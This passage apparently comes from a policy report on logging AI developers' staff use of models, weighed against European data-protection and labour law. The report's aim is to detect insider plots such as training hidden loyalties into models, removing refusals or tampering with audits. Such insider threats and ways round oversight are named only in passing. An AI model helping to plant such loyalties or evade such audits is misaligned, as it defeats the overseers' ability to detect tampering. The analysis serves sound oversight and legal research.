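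Meta's concessions are a poor model for a safety log. A company collecting examples of how people use dropdown menus loses little if some staff pause the recorder for half an hour or never turn it on. But an employee who was plotting something would pause a safety log before every incriminating session. A developer therefore can't reassure staff by letting them decide when to be logged, and has to limit what happens to the log afterwards instead.

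### OpenAI's search for leakers

Meta was collecting new data, but a report about OpenAI suggests how a company can use records it already has. In February 2026, the technology news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI's security staff used a special version of ChatGPT to look for employees who talked to the press. Palazzolo's article, *To catch leakers, OpenAI security staff use a custom ChatGPT*, attributed this to one unnamed source.

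According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the search begins when a news story about the company's internal affairs appears. Security staff feed the text to the model, which has access to internal documents and to employees' emails and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model finds files or channels that contain the published information and shows who could open them. The Decoder says it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way or what makes this version of ChatGPT special. It also does not say who can order a search or whether the model can read employees' own conversations with AI.

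Staff wrote those emails and messages to get their work done, and each news story gives the company a new reason to search them. Before such software existed, an investigator had to guess which of thousands of channels to read. The search still produces only a list of people who could have leaked. If 60 people had access to a document, at least 59 of them may well be innocent. A usage log could shorten the list, perhaps by showing that one of the 60 had asked a model to summarise the document the night before the story appeared. That person might have had a meeting about it in the morning, but would probably be questioned first.

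Companies have good reasons to look for leakers, who can give away trade secrets or details that help someone steal a model. But an employee who leaks a product plan and one who leaks evidence of a concealed safety problem may leave similar records. Software that finds one can also find the other, and the company's leaders may prefer not to distinguish between them.

### Could a log help a power grab?

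A content log can expose employees who might resist a power grab. A whistleblower might use a model to draft a complaint to a regulator, an organiser might use one to draft a message to colleagues, and someone with doubts might type that the project feels wrong and ask what other people have done in that position. A leader planning a power grab could move all three to other work, take away their access to the best models or add them to the next round of layoffs. Retaliation would be hard to prove, even where a whistleblower statute forbids it.

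A log could expose collective action such as an open letter. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to deliberately pace automated AI development. There is no evidence that any company searched its logs for the people behind it. But people who draft and circulate such a letter may well use a model to shorten a paragraph or to check whether signing would breach an employment contract, and some who check may decide not to sign. An employer with a content log could learn about the letter weeks before publication, when a manager might still privately discourage people from signing, and could identify those who had considered signing but never did.

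Errors in monitoring software would hinder an honest reviewer more than a leader who wanted to remove critics. Suppose a company of 5,000 people uses software that flags 80 per cent of the people it is meant to find and 2 per cent of everyone else. A reviewer searching for a single plotter would get about 100 false alarms, and would have to clear each of those people without harming their careers. A leader searching for 50 doubters would find 40 of them, along with 99 people who had no doubts. A leader who didn't care about fairness could include all 139 in a layoff of 500, and few outsiders would notice the pattern.

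Supporters of logging can reply that doing without logs favours the most powerful insiders. If a junior researcher diverts computing power to a private project, colleagues who need it will soon complain, whereas an executive can tell them the project is confidential. Abolishing the log would therefore remove only part of the scrutiny the researcher faces, but nearly all that the executive might face. It might not protect critics much either, since leaders who want to find them can already search emails, chat messages and records of who opened which file, as the report about OpenAI suggests.

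This last point is more convincing for organisers than for other critics. Organisers have to contact colleagues, so they probably leave traces in the company's messages whether or not it logs AI use. A careful whistleblower can do the research at home on a personal phone. But people who only have doubts may have told nobody except the model, so a content log could expose them when email would not. Future whistleblowers will come from this group. A log of only computing power and model access would reveal much less about them and would still record an executive's unexplained training run, so the danger to critics comes mostly from logging content.

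The reply fails if executives are exempt from the log. If the company logs them too but lets them control access, a court or a new chief executive might one day read what they did, if nobody has deleted the record. That may deter a cautious leader a little, but meanwhile that leader can search the log for critics every day. The Forethought researchers want people outside the company to read the log, which would make the reply stronger, but critics would be protected only if executives also could not read anyone else's sessions.

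Staff seldom see how their leaders use AI. On the Claudeonomics leaderboard, anyone at Meta could see that neither Bosworth nor Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was among the 250 heaviest users, but it would not have shown what either man used the models for. None of the companies described here is known to have used a log of AI use to remove critics, or to have caught a plotting executive with one, so the arguments for and against logging both rest on what people with access could do.

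## When does European data-protection law allow the logs?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires an employer to have a legal ground and a stated purpose before it collects personal data about its staff, and it restricts later uses of that data. Regulators can fine a company up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR has no rule specific to AI usage logs, so their legality depends on details such as how much they record and who can read them. A narrow log is probably lawful, but recording everything and letting managers read it almost certainly isn't.

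### Which developers and staff the GDPR covers

Several leading American AI developers have offices in European cities such as Dublin and Munich. The GDPR applies to personal data that a company handles in the context of a European office's activities, even if the data is stored on a server in California. Protection doesn't depend on nationality, so the law covers an American engineer in the Dublin office but generally not an Irish engineer in San Francisco. A developer with no European office can still come under the GDPR if it monitors how people behave inside the EU, which would probably include logging a remote employee in Lisbon. Sending the log to the United States also requires a separate legal arrangement, such as standard contract terms that the European Commission has approved.

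The law is harder to apply to messages that cross the Atlantic. Carolan (2026) writes in *Meta's Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor* that EU privacy law does not permit Meta to track staff in Europe as it tracked its American employees. But Meta's software reportedly caught messages from colleagues abroad too, and a usage log would do the same whenever an engineer in California pasted a Dublin colleague's message into a prompt. A regulator might well hold the European subsidiary responsible for letting the colleague's name and words reach the log without telling its staff, even if the developer argued that it was monitoring only the American.

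### Why a prompt is personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A question about a bug in some code might not seem to relate to anyone. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on how to interpret EU law, considered a similar question in the case of Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland. After failing an exam, Nowak asked the accountants' institute for all the personal data it held about him. The institute sent 17 documents but withheld his exam script, arguing that it contained no personal data.

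The CJEU (2017) held that Nowak's exam script was personal data. Information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them, and his answers were linked to him in all three ways. They showed what he knew and how he thought, the institute used them to judge his ability, and the result could affect his career. The examiner's comments were personal data for the same reasons.

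This reasoning fits prompts well because they show what an employee knows, what puzzles them and how they approach a problem. Even a routine prompt about a bug becomes a way to judge the employee once the company keeps it to review their conduct. A flag such as "Concern: high" resembles an examiner's comment, so it is also the employee's personal data. Metadata is personal data too, since it records what a particular person did and when.

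The GDPR still covers a log that replaces names with codes while the developer keeps the key. In Nowak's case, the court considered it irrelevant whether the examiner knew whose script he was marking, because the institute could match the candidate number to a name. The same reasoning applies to a reviewer who sees only "user 4471".

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as *EDPS v SRB*, concerned coded records sent to an outsider. After a Spanish bank failed in 2017, an EU agency collected comments from former shareholders and creditors and sent some of them, under codes, to the accounting firm Deloitte. The court held that personal opinions are closely linked to the person who expresses them, so a regulator need not analyse their content, purpose and effect separately. It also held that coded records are not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds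 them. If Deloitte had no realistic way to identify who wrote the comments, they might not be personal data for Deloitte. The agency still had to tell people about the transfer, because that duty depends on whether the agency itself could identify them when it collected the comments.

A developer could therefore send coded logs to an outside auditor, who might have few duties under the GDPR, but the developer would have to tell staff about the auditor beforehand. Prompts are also harder to anonymise than short comments about a bank. A prompt that mentions a project, a manager and a conference talk nearly identifies its writer, and an auditor who could easily work out the name would be handling personal data.

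### Finding a legal ground

A company needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. One is consent, but it counts only if people can refuse without suffering for it, and few employees feel free to refuse their employer. Employees may also withdraw consent at any time. A log that depended on consent would not cover anyone planning wrongdoing who refused or withdrew it.

A legal duty to keep a log would be a better ground, but the duty must come from EU law or the law of a member state, so the California law on internal AI use doesn't qualify. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect those models against cyberattack and theft. This supports the case for some logging, but the Act doesn't require developers to record what staff type.

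That leaves legitimate interests, the ground most employers would use. It has three steps:

1. The company identifies a lawful interest that is clear and real, such as preventing the theft of a model.
2. It shows that the log is necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would work about as well.
3. It weighs the interest against the effect on staff, including what they can reasonably expect and how the company protects them.

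The Danish regulator applied the first step strictly to a dental practice that had secretly recorded conversations with an employee. *Workplace Data Privacy Update* (2026), by Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment lawyers, reports that the practice wanted evidence in case the employee sued. The regulator accepted that this could be a legitimate interest in principle, but found no concrete sign at the time of the recordings that the employee planned to sue. An AI developer that logs staff use without evidence of a plot could face a similar objection.

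National law may add rules for employment, but it can't simply give employers an easier way to justify using staff data. During the pandemic, schools in the German state of Hesse streamed lessons by video and asked pupils, but not teachers, for consent. For the teachers, Hesse relied on a rule that let employers use staff data where necessary for the employment relationship. In March 2023 (case C-34/21), the CJEU held that such a rule must contain something specific to employment, including measures to protect employees' dignity and rights. Courts must disregard a rule that merely repeats the GDPR's general conditions, unless it has another basis in the GDPR. Germany's federal law contains a very similar rule, so a developer in Munich can't safely rely on that rule alone to justify its logs.

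An employer and its works council, an elected body of employees, can't agree to lower the standard either. In the CJEU's *MK v K GmbH* (2024), a German company had tested the personnel software Workday on its employees' data. Its agreement with the works council allowed it to send some of the data to its parent company, but it sent more, including salaries and private addresses. The court held that such agreements must respect the GDPR's basic principles, its legal grounds and its rules on sensitive data. Härting, a German law firm, explains that the two sides have some leeway in deciding what is necessary, but judges can review their decision. A German court later awarded 200 euros to the employee who had sued, according to a bulletin from the CJEU. Damages that small wouldn't deter a large AI developer, although a regulator's fine might.

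### Limits on what a developer keeps

Purpose limitation is the rule most relevant to using logs for a new purpose. A company must specify its purposes when it collects data and may not later use the data for an incompatible one. To judge compatibility, the company considers how closely the original and new purposes are linked, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, and how the new use could affect people. The director's layoff list in the earlier example would very probably be unlawful, because detecting stolen passwords has almost nothing to do with choosing whom to dismiss, and the consequences for the engineers would be severe.

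A company might try to avoid the problem by declaring a broad purpose at the outset, such as "security and business operations". A regulator should reject this, because the GDPR requires purposes to be specific and explicit. It is less clear that anyone would complain, since the engineers might never learn of the list.

Data minimisation requires a developer to collect only the data it needs for its purpose. If metadata is enough to detect a stolen password, the developer may not record the text of every prompt for that purpose. Regulators also apply this rule to routine paperwork. Ius Laboris reports that Croatia's regulator faulted an employer for copying its employees' identity cards, and treated the employer's failure to heed its own data-protection officer as an aggravating factor.

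Storage limits work the same way. In Nowak's case the CJEU said that an institute no longer needs to keep exam scripts under candidates' names once nobody can challenge the result. A usage log has no equally clear end point. Someone might discover a secret loyalty two years after an employee trained it into a model, so the developer could argue that it needs the prompts for as long as the model is in use. A regulator might answer that the developer should keep the training data and a record of who changed it, and delete the conversations sooner.

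### When the GDPR favours logging

The GDPR also requires companies to secure personal data, and they sometimes need logs to do so. AI developers hold huge numbers of customer conversations, which employees or their AI agents may be able to open. Without a record of who opened them, a developer would struggle to detect a snooping employee or show a regulator that it controlled access.

France's data-protection regulator, the CNIL, recommended in October 2021 that organisations log who views, changes or deletes personal data, and keep these logs for six months to a year. It accepts periods of up to three years in some cases, such as when there is a particular risk that authorised users will misuse the data. Its security guidance warns employers not to use such logs to count working hours.

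The security duty is of limited help to a safety log because it protects personal data, and a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are not usually treated as personal data. The duty justifies recording that user 4471's agent opened 3,000 customer conversations at midnight, but it gives much less support for recording that the same user asked how auditors look for hidden objectives.

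The Italian regulator took a stricter view of ordinary workplace logs. In April 2025 it fined the Lombardy region 50,000 euros over its records of employees' internet use and email. The region had kept browsing logs for twelve months and email metadata, such as senders, recipients and times, for 90 days. Under the regulator's 2024 guidance, employers should generally keep email metadata for no more than 21 days unless they follow the procedure that Italian labour law prescribes for tools capable of monitoring staff. An AI usage log can reveal at least as much as browsing records, so an Italian office might need stronger reasons than a French one to keep it for six months.

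The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look from the numbers alone, because the CNIL was protecting the people whose records employees might open, while the Italian regulator was protecting the employees. How well a usage log serves each group depends on what it contains. A developer that records every prompt and cites the French retention periods would be relying on advice about logs that contain much less.

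### What staff must know and what they can demand

A developer must tell its staff what it logs, why, on what legal ground, for how long and who receives the data. In the dental case, the Danish regulator said that recording a conversation with an employee is so unexpected that the employer must announce it beforehand. Staff who use a model every day may also not expect a reviewer to read their prompts months later. The notice does not have to list the patterns that trigger an alarm, because listing them would help a plotter avoid them.

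The developer must also write an impact assessment before logging begins if the log is likely to pose a high risk to people, as systematic monitoring of employees usually does. The assessment has to describe the log, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and protections. The developer must consult its data-protection officer, if it has one, and staff or their representatives where appropriate. If a high risk remains despite the protections, it must consult the regulator before logging begins. A serious assessment would have to consider the safety researchers whose normal work looks suspicious, not just the average employee.

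Employees can ask for a copy of their data and find out when people looked at it. In the CJEU's *Pankki S* (2023), an employee of a Finnish bank, who was also its customer, learned that in late 2013 colleagues had looked up his customer records. After the bank dismissed him, he asked who had looked at them, when and why. The bank said it had been checking for a conflict of interest, because someone with his surname owed money to a customer he advised. It refused to name the colleagues.

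The court held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the searches. He was not normally entitled to the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions, because the access log was also their personal data. He could get the names only if he needed them to exercise his rights effectively, and the bank would also have to take the employees' rights into account. If he doubted the reason the bank gave, he could complain to the regulator, which can demand the records.

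This gives staff at an AI developer a check on secondary use of the logs. An employee who suspected that managers were reading her prompts could ask when anyone had opened them and for what purpose. If someone had opened them in the week before her performance review, she would have grounds for a complaint. She might also learn the reader's name if a manager had acted without authority. According to the law firm CLEMENS, a Danish rule of thumb is that the employer must name the person if the requester gives a specific reason for wanting to know, but general curiosity may not be enough.

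An executive who is plotting something has the same right of access, and could ask every month whether anyone had opened their sessions. A truthful answer would warn them of an investigation. The GDPR lets member states restrict access rights by law to protect certain important interests, including the investigation of crimes, but a developer can't create such a restriction in its own policy. It would have to check the law in each country where it has staff before promising reviewers that their work would stay secret.

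Employees can also object, for reasons relating to their own situation, to a log that the company justifies by its legitimate interests. The company must then stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds that override their interests or needs the data for a legal claim. An engineer with a disability who uses the model to draft messages to his doctor might successfully object to the logging of those sessions. He probably could not opt out of all logging of helpful-only models, because exempting even one person would create the gap the log was meant to close.

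If software flags an employee, a person with real authority should decide what happens next. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a Dutch case about four Uber drivers whose accounts the company deactivated after its systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human involvement, partly because it had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to reverse the outcome. An AI developer would risk the same finding if its software locked a researcher out of a model and a junior analyst only clicked to confirm the decision.

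Sensitive data is the most awkward problem for a content log, because when thousands of employees type into a model every day, some will mention an illness or a union meeting. The GDPR gives extra protection to data on subjects such as health, religion, political opinions and trade union membership. Legitimate interests are not enough to justify using this data, and the company needs a separate exception, such as a duty under employment law or the need to defend a legal claim. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the CJEU held that if a company collects a mixed set of data that it can't separate at the time, the extra protection applies to the whole set even if only one item is sensitive.

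A strict reading of the law would make almost any general content log unlawful. A regulator might be more lenient if the developer tried hard to keep sensitive data out of the logs, for instance by giving staff an unlogged model for personal questions and deleting sensitive passages before anyone reads them. Keeping this data out is easier with helpful-only models, since few people need one for personal medical questions.

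### Two schemes put to the test

Suppose an American developer has 400 staff in Dublin and is considering two logging schemes, with legitimate interests as the legal basis for both. The **full archive** would keep every prompt for three years and let managers read them. The **narrow log** would cover only sessions with helpful-only models, keep them for six months under pseudonyms, and let a small review team read them. If each employee sends 50 prompts a day for 220 working days a year, the full archive would hold 13.2 million prompts after three years. If 20 people use helpful-only models and each send 30 prompts a day, the narrow log would hold about 66,000, or 0.5% as many.

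Protecting models from theft and misuse is clearly a legitimate interest, and the GDPR's introductory text gives network security as an example of one. But giving managers access to the full archive suggests that the company also wants to assess staff performance, and it would have to declare and justify that interest separately.

Preventing a power grab is less certain to qualify as a legitimate interest. Nobody is known to have attempted one through an AI developer, and the Danish regulator wanted concrete signs of a threat, although the dental practice in that case was recording one particular employee. In a 2019 case about cameras in a Romanian apartment building, the CJEU held that an interest must not be hypothetical, but that the danger need not always have materialised already. A developer could point to what its models can do, past thefts of trade secrets and published research on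 secret loyalties. Regulators could reasonably disagree about whether this is enough.

They could also object that stopping coups is the state's job. In the 2023 Meta case, the CJEU held that a private company could not, in principle, claim an interest in helping the police fight crime if this was unrelated to its business. The developer's best answer is that it wants to prevent its own staff from misusing its own product, which is much closer to its business than a general wish to protect democracy.

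"Preventing a power grab" may be too vague as a stated purpose for the logs. Staff could not tell which conduct the company was looking for, and a chief executive might decide that an open letter or a union campaign was an illegitimate attempt to gain control. A list of specific acts would be safer: training hidden loyalties into a model, removing its refusals without approval, diverting computing power to a secret project, and tampering with audits or logs. The list might miss an unforeseen method, but the company could add to it and tell staff. The list would also make it easier to recognise when the logs were being used for another purpose, such as finding out who had drafted a complaint to a regulator.

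The full archive almost certainly fails the necessity test. Most prompts to the ordinary models would not help reveal a plot, and letting managers read them doesn't make one easier to find. The company could achieve most of its aims by logging metadata for all staff and content only from the riskiest models.

The case for the narrow log is stronger, because a reviewer usually can't tell a safety test from misuse without reading the text. A regulator might still ask why the company doesn't first reduce the number of people with helpful-only access or require a second person to approve changes to training data. The company would need to show that it had taken these steps or that they leave a real gap. Exempting senior executives would badly weaken its case, because it would struggle to argue that logging everyone else is necessary while leaving out the people most likely to plot.

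**Do the interests of staff outweigh the company's?** They do for the full archive. Staff would have to assume that their manager might read anything they had typed in the past three years, including questions about their health or their rights at work. The company could hardly claim that staff should expect this just because it had told them about it.

The narrow log affects 20 people who know they are using an unusually dangerous tool. Six months is also within the period the CNIL suggests for ordinary access logs. Pseudonyms protect these people less than they would a larger group, because a reviewer who knows the team may recognise a colleague from a single project. The balance therefore depends on who reads the log and on a firm ban on using it to judge performance. A regulator would probably accept the narrow log with those protections, but probably not if managers could obtain the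 key to the pseudonyms on request.

Regulators in different countries may well reach different results. *Worker Data Rights under the GDPR and Beyond* (Gaudio and Nogarede, 2025) compared enforcement in ten EU countries and found it weak and uneven. Italy's regulator had investigated several prominent cases on its own initiative, while Ireland's had been much less active. Actions in France and Germany over Amazon's warehouse systems had different outcomes. Most cases concerned familiar technology such as cameras, email and vehicle tracking, and the EU guidance on employers' legitimate interests was so old that it didn't mention AI. A developer in Dublin might therefore run the full archive for years before a regulator examined it, even though the archive would probably be unlawful from the first day.

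### Britain's separate rules

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and a developer with a London office has to follow it. In 2023 the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published guidance on monitoring workers. Under the guidance, employers should have a clear purpose, choose the least intrusive means and tell workers about the monitoring, except in rare cases that justify secrecy. The guidance also advises against using information from monitoring for a new purpose unless doing so clearly benefits the worker or the information reveals something no employer could reasonably ignore. A reviewer who found evidence of serious fraud by chance could probably report it, but could not report that somebody worked slowly.

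The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a list of "recognised" legitimate interests that a company no longer has to weigh against the interests of the people affected. The list includes preventing or detecting crime and protecting national security. The Act also names network security as an example of an ordinary legitimate interest, which the company must still weigh against those people's interests.

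A power grab could involve crimes such as hacking or fraud, so a British office might use the crime provision to skip the hardest step of the test. It would still have to show that the log was necessary and follow the rules on purpose, minimisation, storage and notice. The provision fits an investigation of one suspicious executive better than a permanent log of all staff, most of whom are not suspected of anything. Many steps towards a power grab may also be legal, and the provision would not cover logging to detect those.

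### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. By early December 2026 the GDPR changes were not yet law. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed its position on 21 October. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), dated 24 November, final negotiations could not begin until the European Parliament had adopted its own position.

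The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not necessarily count as personal for its holder just because someone else could identify the person. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council rejected this and kept the existing definition. The Council would instead add an article on pseudonymised data. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the article reflects *EDPS v SRB*, so the same records could be personal data for a company but not for an independent recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. The article would clarify an outside auditor's duties, but a developer that held the key to the pseudonyms would remain fully responsible for its log.

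The proposed limits on access requests could matter more to staff. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. *Workplace Data Abuses* describes how Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec of the European Trade Union Institute applied the Commission's proposals to four past workplace cases. They concluded that employers would gain more grounds for refusal, for instance by claiming that a worker was collecting evidence for an employment dispute. An employee who requests her data because she thinks her manager used a safety log against her would be collecting such evidence. The Council's version appears narrower. Lewis Silkin gives the example of someone who sends many near-identical requests solely to harm the company, which this employee would not be doing.

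The Council also supports a single EU list of high-risk uses of data, which could settle whether a usage log always needs an impact assessment. It would ease the duty to inform people as well, but only in low-risk situations, so a developer that logs content should not rely on that change.

A separate package, Omnibus IV, is further along. It would exempt companies with fewer than 1,000 employees from keeping a full register of how they use personal data. According to Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD : le registre allégé pour les entreprises de moins de 1 000 salariés* (2026), obligations would remain for high-risk activities. Parliament approved the package on 24 November, but the Council still has to adopt it formally, according to Entrevue's *European Union*. A small developer could eventually stop listing its payroll in the register, but it would probably still have to list a log of what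 its researchers ask an AI model.

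## When may a European employer read the contents, and what say do staff have?

An AI company whose log complies with the GDPR can still get into legal trouble when someone reads it. European human-rights law lets an employer read what staff write at work if it has warned them, has a serious reason and reads no more than it needs. In Germany, an employer with a works council must also get the council's agreement before it starts logging, while in France an employer must consult staff representatives. These rules protect ordinary researchers fairly well, but they do little to ensure that the log covers executives.

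### Private life at work

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence. The Convention binds 46 countries, including the United Kingdom. Employees can't sue a private company at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU court. They must first sue the employer in their own country, and can then complain to the Strasbourg court that the national courts failed to protect them.

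Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Bucharest, lost his job in 2007 after his employer monitored his messages. The company had asked him to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' questions, and the company's rules banned personal use of its computers. That July it circulated a notice saying that it would monitor misconduct and had just dismissed a colleague, partly for using the internet and telephone privately. It recorded everything Bărbulescu wrote on Messenger for just over a week, then asked him to explain himself. He replied that he had used the account only for work. Within the hour the company presented him with 45 pages of messages to his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate.

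Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears the court's most important cases, held that the Romanian courts had not adequately protected Bărbulescu's rights. It said that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". The judges split eleven to six, ten years after he lost his job, and awarded him no damages, according to a summary by the European Court of Human Rights (2017).

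A prompt is sent to a machine rather than a person, so a court might not treat it as correspondence. But the Strasbourg court has also protected records of people's internet use, and it accepts that private life can include professional activities. A researcher's questions about an illness would almost certainly count as private life. The case for protecting a request to fix a bug is weaker, but a reviewer may have to open a session to find out which of the two it contains.

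The Grand Chamber listed six factors for national judges to weigh when an employer monitors communications. Suppose a reviewer wants to read the prompts of a safety researcher whom the software has flagged for asking about hidden objectives:

1. Did the employer give clear notice in advance? The company should have told her, before logging began, that someone might read the text of her prompts. A notice that it "monitors usage for security" would probably be too vague, since Bărbulescu's employer had also warned of monitoring without mentioning that it might read messages.
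2. How intrusive was the monitoring? Judges distinguish between the flow of messages and their content, and consider how much the employer monitored, for how long, and how many people saw the results. One reviewer opening three flagged sessions is much easier to defend than a team reading everything she has typed since spring.
3. Did the employer have a legitimate reason? Reading content requires a weightier reason than recording names and times. A Romanian court had mentioned damage to computer systems, illegal activity online and leaks of trade secrets. The Strasbourg judges called these theoretical, because nobody had suggested that Bărbulescu had exposed the company to any of them. "Preventing a power grab" would have the same weakness if nothing connected this researcher to one.
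4. Would a less intrusive method have worked? The reviewer could first check whether she has an approved project on hidden objectives. If she does, there may be no need to open anything.
5. How serious were the consequences, and did the employer use the results for its declared aim? If the reviewer finds no misuse but tells her manager that she is looking for another job, the company will do badly on this factor.
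6. Did the employee have adequate safeguards? In particular, the employer should not be able to read content unless it has told her beforehand that this could happen. The company should also record when the reviewer opened each session, because the Strasbourg judges criticised the Romanian courts for never establishing when the employer had read the messages.

She must also be able to ask a court to examine how the company handled these points. If the company gave clear notice and the reviewer found no project that explained the flag, opening the three sessions would probably be lawful. Opening them only because the software produced a high score would be riskier, especially if most high scores turn out to be false alarms.

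### Secret monitoring and sessions marked private

Warning a suspect can ruin an investigation, and the Strasbourg court has allowed employers to monitor people secretly in some circumstances. Between February and June 2009, a supermarket near Barcelona recorded losses of about 82,000 euros. Its manager installed visible cameras at the doors and told staff about them, but also hid cameras above the tills. Within ten days, the recordings showed staff stealing goods or letting others take them without paying, and the supermarket dismissed 14 people.

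In *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of Article 8 in a case where a manager had secretly filmed staff. Losses had given the manager reasonable grounds to suspect serious misconduct by several people, and a warning might have defeated the purpose of the filming. The hidden cameras covered only the area around the tills, and only three people watched the recordings before the employees learned of them. The court added that "the slightest suspicion" of wrongdoing would not justify secret filming.

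If a developer discovered that someone had switched off reviews of training data and that a large amount of computing power was missing, it might rely on this ruling to secretly record, for a week or two, the few people able to do both. It couldn't use the ruling to justify secretly logging everyone in the hope of finding a first clue. A court might also demand stronger evidence than in the Spanish case, because a late-night session with a model seems closer to work in a closed office, where the judges said people expect more privacy than at a till in full view of customers.

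A developer that has announced its log should rarely need secret recording. The executive in the earlier scenario would already know that the company kept the prompts and that someone might read them, so a reviewer could open the sessions without telling the executive at the time.

Some staff might try to keep reviewers out by marking their sessions as private. French courts let employers treat files on a work computer as professional unless the employee has identified them as personal. An employer may open those personal files only if the employee is present or has been summoned, except where there is a serious risk or in exceptional circumstances.

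*Libert v. France*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in 2018, shows the limits of this rule. Eric Libert, a manager in the surveillance service of the French railway company SNCF, had named a drive on his work computer "personal data". While he was suspended over another matter, his replacement noticed suspicious documents on the computer. SNCF searched it in his absence, found forged certificates and 1,562 pornographic files, and dismissed him. The French courts held that he could not reserve a whole work drive for himself by renaming it, and noted that SNCF's rules required staff to label such material "private", not "personal". The European Court accepted this reasoning by six votes to one.

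German law is similar on this point. Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) held in *Ordentliche Verdachtskündigung* (2019) that an employer does not necessarily need a suspicion based on facts before it looks at work-computer files that the employee has not marked as private.

Researchers in Paris or Munich should therefore assume that a court would treat an unlabelled prompt to a work model as professional. If the developer let staff mark sessions as private, someone planning misconduct could mark all of theirs. Libert's case suggests that a court would not respect a label on an entire account, and the exception for serious risks might cover a well-founded suspicion of tampering with a model. It would be simpler for the developer to offer private sessions only on ordinary models and tell staff that everything they type into a helpful-only model counts as work.

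### When an employer uses the log to dismiss someone

Disputes about workplace monitoring usually reach a judge after someone has lost their job. The employer then has to show how it learned of the misconduct, and the employee can argue that the court should ignore the evidence.

The best-known German case concerned a web developer. According to Schreiner (2018), *Evidence from long-term keylogger surveillance cannot be used in a dismissal lawsuit*, the developer's employer emailed staff in April 2015 to say that it would log and save all internet traffic, and asked anyone who disagreed to object. Nobody did, and the employer then installed software on his computer that recorded every keystroke and took regular screenshots. The recordings showed him programming a computer game and handling email for his father's company. He admitted to spending about three hours on the game over several months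 and up to ten minutes a day on the emails, but the recordings suggested much more.

In July 2017 the Federal Labour Court refused to consider the recordings, so the employer couldn't prove its case and the man got his job back. The court held that his silence was not consent, and that the company had played down in the email what it intended to record. It compared the software to constant video surveillance, which an employer could justify only with evidence suggesting a serious breach by that employee. But it indicated that the employer could have kept his browser history without such suspicion.

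Metadata on model use resembles a browser history, and a recorder on a researcher's laptop is close to the software the court condemned. A content log is harder to place between the two. It captures every word a person types to the model, but not their other work, and a researcher who knows about it can choose what to type. A German court would probably more readily accept a content log confined to helpful-only models than one covering an assistant that staff use all day.

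The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Außerordentliche Kündigung* (2016) held that an employer investigating a possible crime needs only a simple initial suspicion, but that this must go beyond vague hints and conjecture. The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Außerordentliche Kündigung* (2017), which concerned surveillance by a detective, held that covert monitoring can also be lawful for serious breaches of duty that are not crimes, if facts support a concrete suspicion. An automated flag alone may not meet this standard, since most flags will probably be false alarms. A flag together with an unexplained change to the training data would be much stronger evidence.

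However, employees can't count on a German court to exclude the log. In June 2023 the Federal Labour Court considered a foundry's claim that a signposted camera had shown a worker leaving before a shift he was paid for. It held that judges may normally use recordings made openly of deliberate misconduct, even if the employer did not fully comply with data-protection law. If a company dismissed a researcher for deliberately training a secret loyalty into a model, the researcher would probably have little success arguing that the company had kept the prompts a month too long.

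France's highest court for employment disputes took a stricter approach to security logs in April 2025. The company IGC had dismissed a branch manager for gross misconduct. According to *Exploitation du fichier de journalisation informatique à des fins probatoires*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, the company accused him of deleting its files and sending work documents to his personal email address. A bailiff gathered evidence for this by matching the company's computer logs with messages from the network address of his computer. An appeal court accepted the evidence because it thought the address identified only a machine.

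The Cour de cassation (2025) overturned that judgment. It held that the address was personal data because it indirectly identified the man, and that the company had collected the logs for one purpose and then used them, without his consent, to check on him individually. The court therefore found the evidence unlawful and sent the case to another appeal court.

The ruling is a warning to any developer that introduces a log to detect stolen passwords and later uses it to build a case against an employee. But the court's emphasis on consent is odd because, as CMS points out, the GDPR offers other legal grounds, and France's regulator says employees can rarely consent freely. The court did not publish the decision in its official bulletin, which suggests it may not have meant to set a general rule. A developer would still be safer if it stated from the start that it might use the log to investigate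 individuals for specific acts, such as removing a model's refusals without approval.

In France, too, courts can sometimes admit unlawful evidence. According to *L'admission des preuves illicites et déloyales* (2025), published by the trade union confederation CFDT, a December 2023 ruling allowed civil courts to admit some evidence they had previously rejected, although admission remains the exception. The evidence must be indispensable to proving the case, and the intrusion must be strictly proportionate to the aim. According to CMS, a party has to ask the court to weigh these points. IGC had not done so, because it maintained that its evidence was lawful.

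Excluding evidence protects staff only when their employer has to produce the log in court. A manager who reads a researcher's prompts and then passes her over for promotion may never have to explain the decision to a judge. Staff therefore need some control over the log before anyone uses it, which works councils can sometimes provide.

### The works council's right to agree

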